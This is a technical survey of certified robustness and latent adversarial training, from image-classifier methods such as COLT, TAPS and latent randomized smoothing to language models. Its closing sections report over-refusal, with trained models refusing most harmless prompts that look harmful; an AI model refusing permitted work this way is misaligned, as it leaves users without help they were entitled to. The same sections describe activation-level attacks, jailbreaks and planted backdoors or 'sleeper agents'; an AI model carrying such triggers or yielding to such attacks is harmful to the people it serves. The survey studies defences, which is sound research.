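Networks trained on PGD examples resist attacks but are hard to verify. Training on IBP bounds makes verification easy but lowers accuracy, because the network has to classify correctly even under overly pessimistic bounds. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combined the two approaches in convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT). A verifier computes the region of latent vectors, PGD searches it for a vector that would make the proof fail, and the back part of the network trains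 on that vector.

COLT describes the region as a zonotope, the set of all points a + Ae, where a is the centre, A is a matrix and each entry of e lies between −1 and 1. Several activations can depend on the same entry of e, so a zonotope can keep relations that a box loses. In the small network from the first section, with x between 0.4 and 1.6, the zonotope is

(1, 1) + 0.6e · (1, −1).

The zonotope contains exactly the reachable vectors, while the box around them also contains the harmful point (0.4, 0.4). When there are unstable ReLUs, a zonotope also has to include some unreachable vectors.

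*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes how COLT trains a network in stages. COLT first trains all layers on images perturbed by PGD. It then freezes the first layer, computes the region at that layer's output, and trains the remaining layers on the vectors that PGD finds in that region. It freezes the next layer and repeats the procedure.

A penalty keeps the region from growing too much at the next layer. For a unit whose incoming value lies between l and u, the penalty is

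max(−l, 0) · max(u, 0).

The penalty is zero for a stable unit. For an unstable one, the zonotope encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram of width u − l and height −lu/(u − l). The penalty equals the parallelogram's area, −lu, so it measures how loose the approximation is.

On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev reached 78.4% clean accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe. The best competing results at the time were 71.5% and 54.0%.

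The method needs a lot of computation. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that a four-layer network takes almost two days to train. Certifying all 10,000 test images can take several more days, according to the notes published with the code (ETH Zurich, 2020). Both problems are related to freezing the layers before the cut. The latent search never changes these layers, so they don't learn to produce tight bounds. Fast bound propagation then fails on the finished network, so Balunovic and Vechev had to use a mixed-integer solver.

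Training against harmful latent vectors doesn't necessarily tighten the bounds either, because *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) found that these vectors lay far from the edge of the computed region. The paper's method, AdvIBP, therefore includes the bounds in the training loss. Attacking only the input gave competitive results, and most of the gain from attacking hidden layers came from the first two.

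Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, changed how COLT treats images that the network misclassifies. The usual loss pulls such an image and its perturbed versions towards the correct label, which can make the predictions around it unstable. Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the original and perturbed images, with most weight on misclassified images. Certified accuracy rose to 62.8%, with clean accuracy of 77.7%. Their own run of COLT gave 58.6% certified and 80.0% clean accuracy, compared with the published 60.5% and 78.4%, so a gap of about 2 points between methods may not mean much.

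### Combining an over-estimate with an under-estimate

Mao and colleagues wanted a better estimate of the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause. IBP overestimates this loss, with errors that grow from layer to layer, while PGD underestimates it whenever the search misses the worst point. Their method, TAPS, runs IBP from the image to a hidden layer and PGD from there to the output.

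In the small network, the errors can offset each other. With x between 0.4 and 1.6, the true lowest margin is 1, but IBP gives −0.2. If PGD starts at the centre of the box, (1, 1), and takes a single step of 0.25, it reaches (0.75, 0.75), where the margin is 0.5. This is closer to the true value than the IBP bound is, because the search stopped before it reached the corner that no input can produce.

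A longer search would find that corner and also return −0.2, because the back part here is linear and IBP is exact on it. In a deeper back part, IBP would add errors at every layer, which PGD avoids. The two errors need not cancel on a particular image, so Mao and colleagues measured the overall error against exact values from a mixed-integer solver on a small MNIST network. The average error of TAPS was about a fifth of that of SABR, the best earlier method, which finds an adversarial image and then runs IBP on a small box around it. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's.

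TAPS works without a strong attack. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, it reached 93.36% certified accuracy with a single attack step, compared with 93.62% with 20 steps and 93.15% for IBP training.

### How gradients cross the cut

To train the front part as well, TAPS needs the derivative of the latent vector found by PGD with respect to the limits of the box. If an activation ends at its lower limit, raising that limit slightly raises the activation by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. If the activation ends inside the box, the derivative is 0. These exact values are poor training signals, because most of them can be zero and a tiny movement of the box can switch one from 0 to 1.

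Mao and colleagues replace them with a rule that they call the gradient connector. Let t be the position of an activation between its limits, with t = 0 at the lower limit and t = 1 at the upper one. The rule sets

derivative with respect to the lower limit: max(0, 1 − 2t)

derivative with respect to the upper limit: max(0, 2t − 1).

At t = 0.1, the lower limit receives 80% of the gradient and the upper limit receives none. The front part therefore learns to move the side of the box nearest the harmful vector that PGD found. These derivatives are made up, but training worked better with them than with the exact ones. They also let both parts learn together, which COLT's freezing prevents.

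TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because a single attack on the usual cross-entropy loss can miss a misclassification. Suppose there are three classes, and at one latent vector both wrong classes score 0.1 below the correct one. The loss is ln(1 + 2e^(−0.1)), or about 1.03. At another vector, one wrong class scores 0.1 above the correct one and the other scores 2 below it, so the loss is about 0.81. An attack that maximises the loss picks the first vector, even though the network misclassifies only the second. In one experiment with a very short back part, training with a single attack gave 31.47% clean accuracy, compared with 97.94% for separate attacks.

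### Why a low training loss is not a proof

A low TAPS loss means that PGD found no serious failure in the box, but it may have missed one. Mao and colleagues therefore call the training method unsound and certify the finished network with a separate branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BAB. It analyzes the whole network, starting from the image, so its certificate doesn't depend on the training method being sound.

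Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss so that training also favours networks with tight bounds, because the verifier still has to be able to finish. They also set the weight of each factor's gradient. The table gives results on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The last two rows cover only the part of the test set that the verifier processed within two days.

| Training loss | Clean (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds per image |
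|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.60 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Product, TAPS weighted 5 to 1 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| Product, TAPS weighted 20 to 1 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS alone | 98.50 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

The true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the network trained on the TAPS loss alone, that range is 17.5% to 94.5%. This network may be as robust as the others, but the verifier can't determine whether it is.

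The best place for the cut depends on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving the cut towards the input raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. MN-BAB could turn part of this gain into certified accuracy, but less precise verifiers soon failed. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with only one ReLU layer after the cut.

### What certified training has achieved

The table shows the clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, that Mao and colleagues report. TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from a small box around an adversarial image. SortNet builds a limited Lipschitz constant into the network's activation functions and does not search for adversarial images.

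| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | not reported |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| TAPS | 75.09 / 61.56 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 28.34 / 20.82 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

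At small budgets, the latent search clearly helps compared with IBP alone. However, STAPS beats SABR by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, and the comparison leaves out the 62.8% that Xu and colleagues reported three years earlier for a four-layer network. At 8/255, the latent search adds almost no certified accuracy. TAPS scores 0.13 points above IBP and STAPS 0.32 below, while SortNet beats both TAPS and STAPS by more than 5 points.

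Networks certified at the larger budget also have much lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SortNet scored about 30 points below Park and Lee's PGD-trained network. The networks differ in design, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

These figures date from 2023, so newer methods may do better. Better figures alone wouldn't show that certified networks are ready for use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. They point out that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much.

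### Adding noise at the hidden layer

Exact verification becomes impractical for large networks, but randomised smoothing works even on ImageNet. It classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of a vector, usually the image itself. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, pB the same for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The vote then stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

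r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The formula follows from how much a shift can change the two probabilities. Moving the centre of the noise by a distance s can lower the winner's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ) and raise the runner-up's to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). These bounds are equal when s = r. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

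Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Sampling usually requires passing more than 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the whole network.

*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) reduces this work by adding the noise at a hidden layer, so the front part of the network runs once per image and only the back part runs for every noisy copy. This gives a radius r around the latent representation g(x). But the attacker changes the image, so the radius has to be translated back to the input.

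### From a latent radius to an input radius

Suppose that the front part has the Lipschitz constant L. For an altered image x′,

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

If x′ is less than r/L away from x, the right-hand side is below r. The latent representation of x′ then lies inside the certified ball, and the vote doesn't change. A latent radius of r therefore guarantees an input radius of at least r/L. (Zeng and colleagues' theorem attaches L to the back part, but their proof uses the front part's constant, as it must.)

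The same argument covers an attacker who changes both the image and the activations. If the latent perturbation is d, the decision stays the same as long as L‖x′ − x‖ + ‖d‖ < r. In split computing, the server would have to add the noise after receiving the tampered activations.

The rule can greatly underestimate the true input radius. The small network has a latent radius of 0.5 in the maximum norm, and its front part has L = 1 because neither activation changes by more than x does. The rule therefore guarantees an input radius of only 0.5, but the true radius is unlimited because no change to x can flip the decision.

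Dividing by L removes part of the scaling problem of latent budgets. If both activations grow tenfold, the latent radius becomes 5 and L becomes 10, so the input radius is still 0.5. If only z1 grows tenfold, the latent radius is about 0.91 and L is again 10, so the guaranteed input radius shrinks to 0.09, even though the network computes the same function. The rule works best when the front part stretches all directions equally.

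It doesn't require smoothing. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, consider cases such as spam filters, where the attacker wants only to make spam look legitimate. Their classifier first applies a feature map with a known Lipschitz constant L and then a convex function s, which is positive for spam. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

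s(z′) ≥ s(z) + ∇s(z) · (z′ − z).

The score stays positive as long as the distance between z and z′ is less than s(z) divided by the dual norm of the gradient. Dividing this latent radius by L gives an input radius without sampling or any chance of error. In the small network, the margin is 1 and the gradient's dual norm is 2, which gives the same 0.5 as before. The guarantee is one-sided because it doesn't cover attacks that make a legitimate message look like spam.

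### Layers that preserve length

Computing a tight Lipschitz constant for a deep network is hard, and a loose one makes the guaranteed radius small. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by building the front part of the network from layers whose constant is known in advance.

A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It preserves the length of every vector, because

‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = vᵀv = ‖v‖².

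With v = x′ − x, this means that the distance between two inputs stays the same and L is 1. Ordinary training would soon destroy this property. One remedy is the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Q stays orthogonal as training adjusts A. For example, if A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), Q is a rotation by 90°. A convolution needs an extra step because it acts on a grid of values. A Fourier transform splits it into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and each of these can then be orthogonal. Zeng and colleagues explain this construction, but their code uses a related one from another paper.

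They also replace ReLU, which can discard part of the signal, with GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. Sorting reorders the numbers without changing the vector's length. For shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, they use α · block(x) + (1 − α) · x with α between 0 and 1, so the constant is at most α + (1 − α) = 1.

In the front part, only the orthogonal layers leave all distances unchanged, although Zeng and colleagues write that the whole front part does. GroupSort turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2), so the distance between them drops from about 1.41 to 0. The certificate is still valid, because it depends only on an upper limit on how much the front part stretches distances. Where distances shrink, the true input radius is larger than the certified one.

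### Accuracy, radius and time saved

In the main experiments, the front part contained about half of the layers. The table shows what changed when Zeng and colleagues moved the noise from the input to the hidden layer. The radius is averaged over test images, and the time is per certified image.

| Data and σ | Accuracy (%) | Average input radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 80.78 → 77.56 | 0.472 → 0.444 | 11.2 → 7.9 |
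| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 68.24 → 66.68 | 0.564 → 0.533 | 12.7 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 49.35 → 50.72 | 0.532 → 0.524 | 13.0 → 8.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 73.89 → 69.69 | 0.654 → 0.532 | 99.8 → 47.9 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 71.92 → 68.45 | 1.166 → 1.063 | 87.7 → 48.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 69.19 → 65.07 | 2.123 → 1.854 | 87.9 → 46.9 |

Certification took 30% to 39% less time on CIFAR-10 and about half as long on ImageNet. The radius shrank most on ImageNet at σ = 0.25. Zeng and colleagues report a loss of 14.07% there, but their own figures give 18.7%.

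Replacing fewer layers with orthogonal ones seems to give a better balance of accuracy and speed. With 5 of 18 layers replaced on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5, accuracy was 68.09% and the average radius was 0.561, almost the same as for smoothing at the input, but certification took 24% less time. With 13 of 18 layers replaced, certification time fell by more than half, but so many orthogonal layers limited what the network could learn. Even without noise, its accuracy was only 79.40%, compared with 93.15% for the ordinary network.

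Zeng and colleagues had also hoped to save time by adding noise to a smaller vector. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the latent representation was about ten times larger than the image (32,768 numbers instead of 3,072), so the saving came from skipping layers. Making the vector smaller conflicts to some extent with preserving lengths, because a linear map to fewer dimensions has to send some nonzero vectors to zero.

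### Certificates for concepts instead of pixels

Smoothing at a hidden layer can also certify robustness to changes that people would describe in words. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it to study concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derive the class from them. Earlier studies disagreed on whether this design makes a classifier more robust.

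Zhang and colleagues place an image generator before the classifier and perturb the generator in two ways. The first adds Gaussian noise to the generator's latent code, which gives a certified radius as in ordinary smoothing. The second flips each concept inside the generator with a fixed probability, which gives a certified number of flips. They apply both tests to an ordinary classifier and a concept model with the same backbone.

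The concept model did not consistently outperform the ordinary classifier. On generated pictures of 200 bird species, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy and larger certified radii under latent noise. Under concept flips, the concept model's certified radius was similar or smaller. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the models instead of certifying them, the concept model was more robust to latent attacks but less robust to concept attacks.

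On an easier dataset with ten classes, both models kept 100% accuracy and had nearly identical latent radii. The radii may be this close partly because of the sampling. Each estimate used 1,000 noisy copies, which limits the certified radius to about 2.5σ even if the model classifies every copy the same way. Two models with very different true radii could both reach that limit.

These certificates don't cover arbitrary pixel changes, and the transfer rule can't extend them to do so. Here the map g runs from the latent code to the image, and its Lipschitz constant limits how much a small latent shift can change the image. A certificate for pixels would need every slightly changed image to come from a nearby latent code, but most changed images may not come from any code at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their tests don't replace pixel-level evaluation. They also used only generated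 images on which both models agreed, and took the shared prediction as the correct label.

### Whether a robust front part is enough

The transfer rule is safe for one image and an input budget ε if Lε is below the back part's latent radius r. Both parts matter, because even a small change in the front part's output can change the decision if the back part is very sensitive. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) ask whether training only the front part to be robust can be enough.

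They call a front part g semirobust if its output still allows someone to recover the label under attack. Formally, with labels y of +1 or −1, there must be some function G for which

E[ min over δ of y · G(g(x + δ)) ] ≥ γ.

E is the average over the data and γ measures how robust g is. A condition like this is necessary because if allowed changes to a cat picture and a dog picture can lead to the same latent vector, any back part will misclassify one of them. But the condition only guarantees that a suitable G exists, and the network's actual back part may be a different function.

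Under their theorem, the later layers are also robust if they depend strongly enough on the earlier ones, meaning that the mutual information between neighbouring layers exceeds some threshold. The result relies mainly on a further assumption that, under every allowed perturbation, each later layer raises the average score y · G by at least 1 + U. Here U is an upper bound on another measure of dependence between the two neighbouring layers.

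This assumption almost amounts to the conclusion. That measure of dependence never averages less than 1, so the score has to rise by at least 2 at each layer. If G returns a label, the score lies between −1 and 1, so it can rise by 2 only if the earlier layer's answers are all wrong and the later layer's are all right. If G can return any number, multiplying the later G by a large constant meets the condition, provided that the later layer's average score under attack is already positive. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect robustness to spread from the front part by itself.

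The experiments support the same conclusion. Craig and colleagues attached the front part of an adversarially trained network to the back part of an ordinary one, then froze the front part and trained only the back part adversarially. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 12 layers in the back part.

| Network and data | Whole network robust | Robust front, ordinary back | After training the back |
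|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.45 | 16.60 | 40.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.38 | 1.16 | 17.90 |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 41.66 | 28.32 | 43.29 |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 20.32 | 0.07 | 21.50 |

Networks with a robust front part and an ordinary back part lost between a third and nearly all of the full network's robustness. When only the last four layers were ordinary, ResNet-18 still reached 32.12% on CIFAR-10, but WideResNet-34 fell to 4.68% on CIFAR-100.

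Training the back part restored the robustness within one to eight passes through the data on average. The figures in the last column are the best of up to ten trials, so the small gains over the original network may be due to selection. The procedure saved no computation here, because the robust front part came from a network that Craig and colleagues had already trained adversarially as a whole.

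Mutual information didn't distinguish robust back parts from fragile ones, because it was often as high in ordinary back parts as in the retrained ones. Craig and colleagues concede that this measure alone may not capture what matters. They tested robustness only with attacks, so none of these networks has a certificate.

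## Language models attacked and trained at their activations

The networks in the earlier sections mostly receive pixels or signal values, which an attacker can change by any small amount. A language model instead receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't move part of the way between them, so a gradient attack can't change the text in small steps.

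An embedding layer turns each discrete token into a continuous vector, and each later layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. This running sum, one vector per token, is called the residual stream. Gradients with respect to it are easy to compute, so researchers perturb it to attack and train language models.

Whether an outsider can alter the residual stream directly depends on the system. An ordinary user can send only text, but Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, points to two designs that feed vectors into the model. Some retrieval systems add retrieved documents as activations, and some models that accept pictures insert encoded images between the text tokens. Anyone who controls the retrieval system could choose those vectors freely, while someone who can change only the picture is limited to vectors the image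 encoder can produce.

### How much text one token's activations can fix

Fort measured how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate by changing the activations of the first few tokens, right after the embedding layer. Each trial used a random context and a random target sequence. Gradient descent then adjusted the perturbation for 300 steps, and the attack succeeded if the model produced the target exactly, token by token. The main result is a formula for t_max, the target length at which half the attacks succeed:

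t_max = κ · f · a / n.

Here a is the number of attacked tokens, f is the share of their activations that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different pairs of context and target for which the same perturbation has to work. The attack multiplier κ depends on the model. It was about 128 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, so changing one token's activations determined more than 100 later tokens. Twelve combinations of a, f and n fitted the formula on this model.

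An attack can work even when the attacked token is far from the target. In a model with 70 million parameters, placing up to 100 random tokens between them had no visible effect on the attack. With 2,000 in between, changing one token's activations could still determine about 8 target tokens.

### Whether the number of dimensions explains the control

Fort's explanation counts bits. If each token has m activations of p bits, an attacker who changes them all controls mp bits. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of size V takes log2 V bits. If the attacker needs χ input bits for every output bit, then

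κ = m·p / (χ · log2 V).

In the 70-million-parameter model, one token has 512 activations of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Attacking these activations fixed 24.2 output tokens of 15.6 bits each, or about 378 bits. The ratio of the two bit counts, χ, is therefore about 21.7. If χ were the same for every model, κ would grow in proportion to m.

| Model | Activations per token (m) | Tokens fixed (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
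|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Fort calls χ surprisingly constant. This roughly holds for the Pythia family, where χ lies between 15 and 25, but less so for the whole table. Three models have 2,048 activations per token, and κ differs threefold among them. Pythia-2.8B has more activations per token than Pythia-1.4B, yet its κ is 18% lower. The number of activations clearly matters, but something else must matter too, perhaps how the model was trained. Some of the variation may also come from the search, which stopped after 300 steps, so κ is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

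In a second test, Fort attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing tokens instead of changing activations. The search tried the whole vocabulary at one position after another, and it took about 8 replaced tokens to control one output token. A token carries about 520 times fewer bits than its activations do, and the token attack was about 200 times weaker than the activation attack. The resulting χ is 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for activations. These values differ by a factor of 2.6, which is reasonably close for such a simple theory, although a better search over tokens would widen the gap.

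Neither test provides much evidence about small perturbations. Fort set no limit on perturbation size, and in the main experiments the attacker controlled every token of the context, so adding a perturbation amounted to replacing the context's activations altogether. The results show what an attacker can make the rest of the model produce, but not that the activations of an ordinary prompt lie close to a harmful point. Fort hypothesizes more broadly that adversarial examples exist because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs. This hypothesis concerns nearby points, so testing it would require a limit on perturbation size, which Fort leaves to later work.

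### Training against a perturbation that spoils the right answer

In latent adversarial training, which earlier work had applied to image classifiers, the perturbation is only a training tool. Casper and colleagues use an untargeted version, in which the perturbation makes the right answer y less likely:

minimise over the weights: the sum over examples of max L(h(g(x) + d), y), where ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, and PGD searches for d. Casper and colleagues found by trial that perturbing a fairly early layer worked best. They used layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. In Llama 2, perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the quantities inside the attention operation.

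To test robustness to unforeseen failures, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors (hidden responses to particular triggers) in each model. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data while perturbing the hidden layer, perturbing the input, or adding random noise to the hidden layer. For text, the input perturbation changed the embeddings.

Each run gives a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, so the comparison uses the area under the curve of best trade-offs. On an image classifier, the hidden-layer method improved this area by 68% more than input perturbations did, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage was only about 1%.

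The results on Llama 2 were mixed. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, then tried to remove the undesirable behaviour by training on desirable text alone. On one dataset, hidden-layer training suppressed harmful text better, while embedding training removed backdoors better. On the other, hidden-layer training removed the same backdoors better, and no method stood out at suppressing undesirable text. All three methods, including random noise, strengthened the backdoors under some settings.

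### Steering towards a specified bad answer

An untargeted perturbation is chosen to make the right answer less likely, whether the model then produces gibberish or harmful text. Suppose the right answer is a refusal. One perturbation lowers the refusal's probability to 0.1 and makes the model produce gibberish, while another lowers it to 0.2 and makes the model comply with a harmful request. The losses are −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6. The search selects the perturbation with the higher loss, which is the one that produces gibberish, so the model isn't trained to resist giving the harmful answer.

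Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore specify the bad answer. Each training prompt comes with a harmless completion y and a harmful one y′. The perturbation makes y′ more likely, and the weights then change to favour y despite the perturbation. If training also pushes the model away from y′, both steps fit into one objective, which Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) write out in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*:

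minimise over the weights, maximise over d: L(h(g(x) + d), y) − L(h(g(x) + d), y′).

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own l2 budget, and only at prompt tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they either mix harmless conversations into the training or add a penalty when the model's predictions on such conversations drift from the original model's. The penalty generally worked better.

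Assogba and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 6, with 16 PGD steps followed by four weight updates, on all four models they trained. The same budget doesn't have the same effect in every model. Layers usually normalise the residual stream before using it, so the effect depends roughly on how far the perturbation turns the vector. A perturbation of length 6 at a right angle to the vector turns it by about 5.7° if the vector has length 60, but only about 0.6° if it has length 600. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

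### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training forbids. Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers. The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its first two columns summarise six kinds of attack. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores answers in conversation from 0 to 1.

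| Training | Average attack success (%) | Most successful attack (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 19.6 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 0.839 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 6.0 | 14.3 | 63.9 | 0.836 | 1 |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 1.8 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 0.829 | 9 |

The perturbations cut the remaining successful attacks by more than two thirds and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The table has no version that perturbs only the embeddings, so it doesn't show how much of this comes from perturbing the hidden layers. The true success rates may all be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed. But they also found prompts by hand that still worked against the trained model.

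On Llama 2, the latent method matched or outperformed R2D2, which trains on adversarial text found by a search over tokens, on all but one measure. It used more than 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times less GPU time. Untargeted perturbations protected the model similarly well against some attacks and much less well against others.

Specifying the bad behaviour also helped with backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored to answer harmful requests, and trained them, without using the trigger, to prefer harmless answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, four of the models initially scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Preference training alone raised their scores to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding latent perturbations raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. MMLU scores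 fell by less than one percentage point.

They suggest that this solves the "sleeper agent" problem, where a model behaves well until a hidden trigger appears and adversarial training fails to remove the triggered behaviour. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they didn't test the original sleeper agents and their method relied on knowing roughly what the backdoor would make the model do. That knowledge may also explain why they did better than Casper and colleagues, whose backdoors produced nonsense text unrelated to the training data.

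The third application was unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. When Sheshadri and colleagues added latent perturbations to a method for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, a familiarity score measured with summaries of the books in the prompt fell from 0.116 to 0.039. The MMLU score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. In a test on hazardous biology and computer security, the perturbations made the knowledge harder to recover but didn't erase it. Brief retraining recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% without latent perturbations.

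### Lost usefulness

Later evaluations confirmed the robustness but found larger losses in capability than those measured on MMLU. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs only the embeddings, and with its own method, LPA. GCG uses gradients to search for adversarial text, while PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

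| Model and training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 27 | 25 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3, LAT | 0 | 2 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 1 | 26 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3, LPA | 0 | 3 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 0.734 |
| Llama 2, original | 40 | 15 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 0.632 |
| Llama 2, LAT | 0 | 0 | 43.8 | 7.7 | 0.189 |
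| Llama 2, CAT | 16 | 37 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 0.555 |
| Llama 2, LPA | 34 | 11 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 0.618 |

LAT stopped nearly all the attacks, but Llama 3 lost 30 points on GSM8K and fewer than 2 on MMLU. A multiple-choice test may miss much of the damage because it doesn't require the model to write a long, correct chain of text. The LAT version of Llama 2 was barely usable for conversation.

The choice of harmless test prompts matters as much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 3 model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Le and colleagues used a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and a LAT model refused 99.6% of them.

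Assogba and colleagues tested LAT on four models and 13 jailbreaks. Their own method, CC-Delta, leaves the weights unchanged. It finds internal features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model is running. For fixed settings, this amounts to adding one precomputed vector to the activations, so the defence is itself a latent perturbation. LAT reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on three of the models. On Llama 3.1, CC-Delta was about as safe as LAT and clearly more useful. Developers can also adjust CC-Delta's strength without retraining, whereas LAT's balance between safety and usefulness is fixed once training ends.

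### Training on 66 statements about personality

LPA changes the training data instead of the perturbation. It trains on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and uses no harmful requests. A latent perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to disagree anyway.

According to Le and colleagues, LAT uses about 150,000 harmless and 4,500 harmful examples and takes 45 to 90 minutes, while LPA takes 5 to 10 minutes. The table above supports their claim of robustness for Llama 3 but not for Llama 2, on which GCG still succeeded 34% of the time. They also claim that usefulness falls by 0.9% at worst, but their MT-Bench score for Llama 3 fell from 0.794 to 0.734. LPA also refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, almost as many as LAT did.

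A later version did better on this last point. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained Qwen3-8B using 16 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 6, perturbing the embeddings and four hidden layers. Attack success fell to nearly zero. The trained model refused 66% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for the model trained with LAT. It also kept its scores on standard tests, partly because Merzouk and colleagues stopped training at the most robust point before those scores began to fall.

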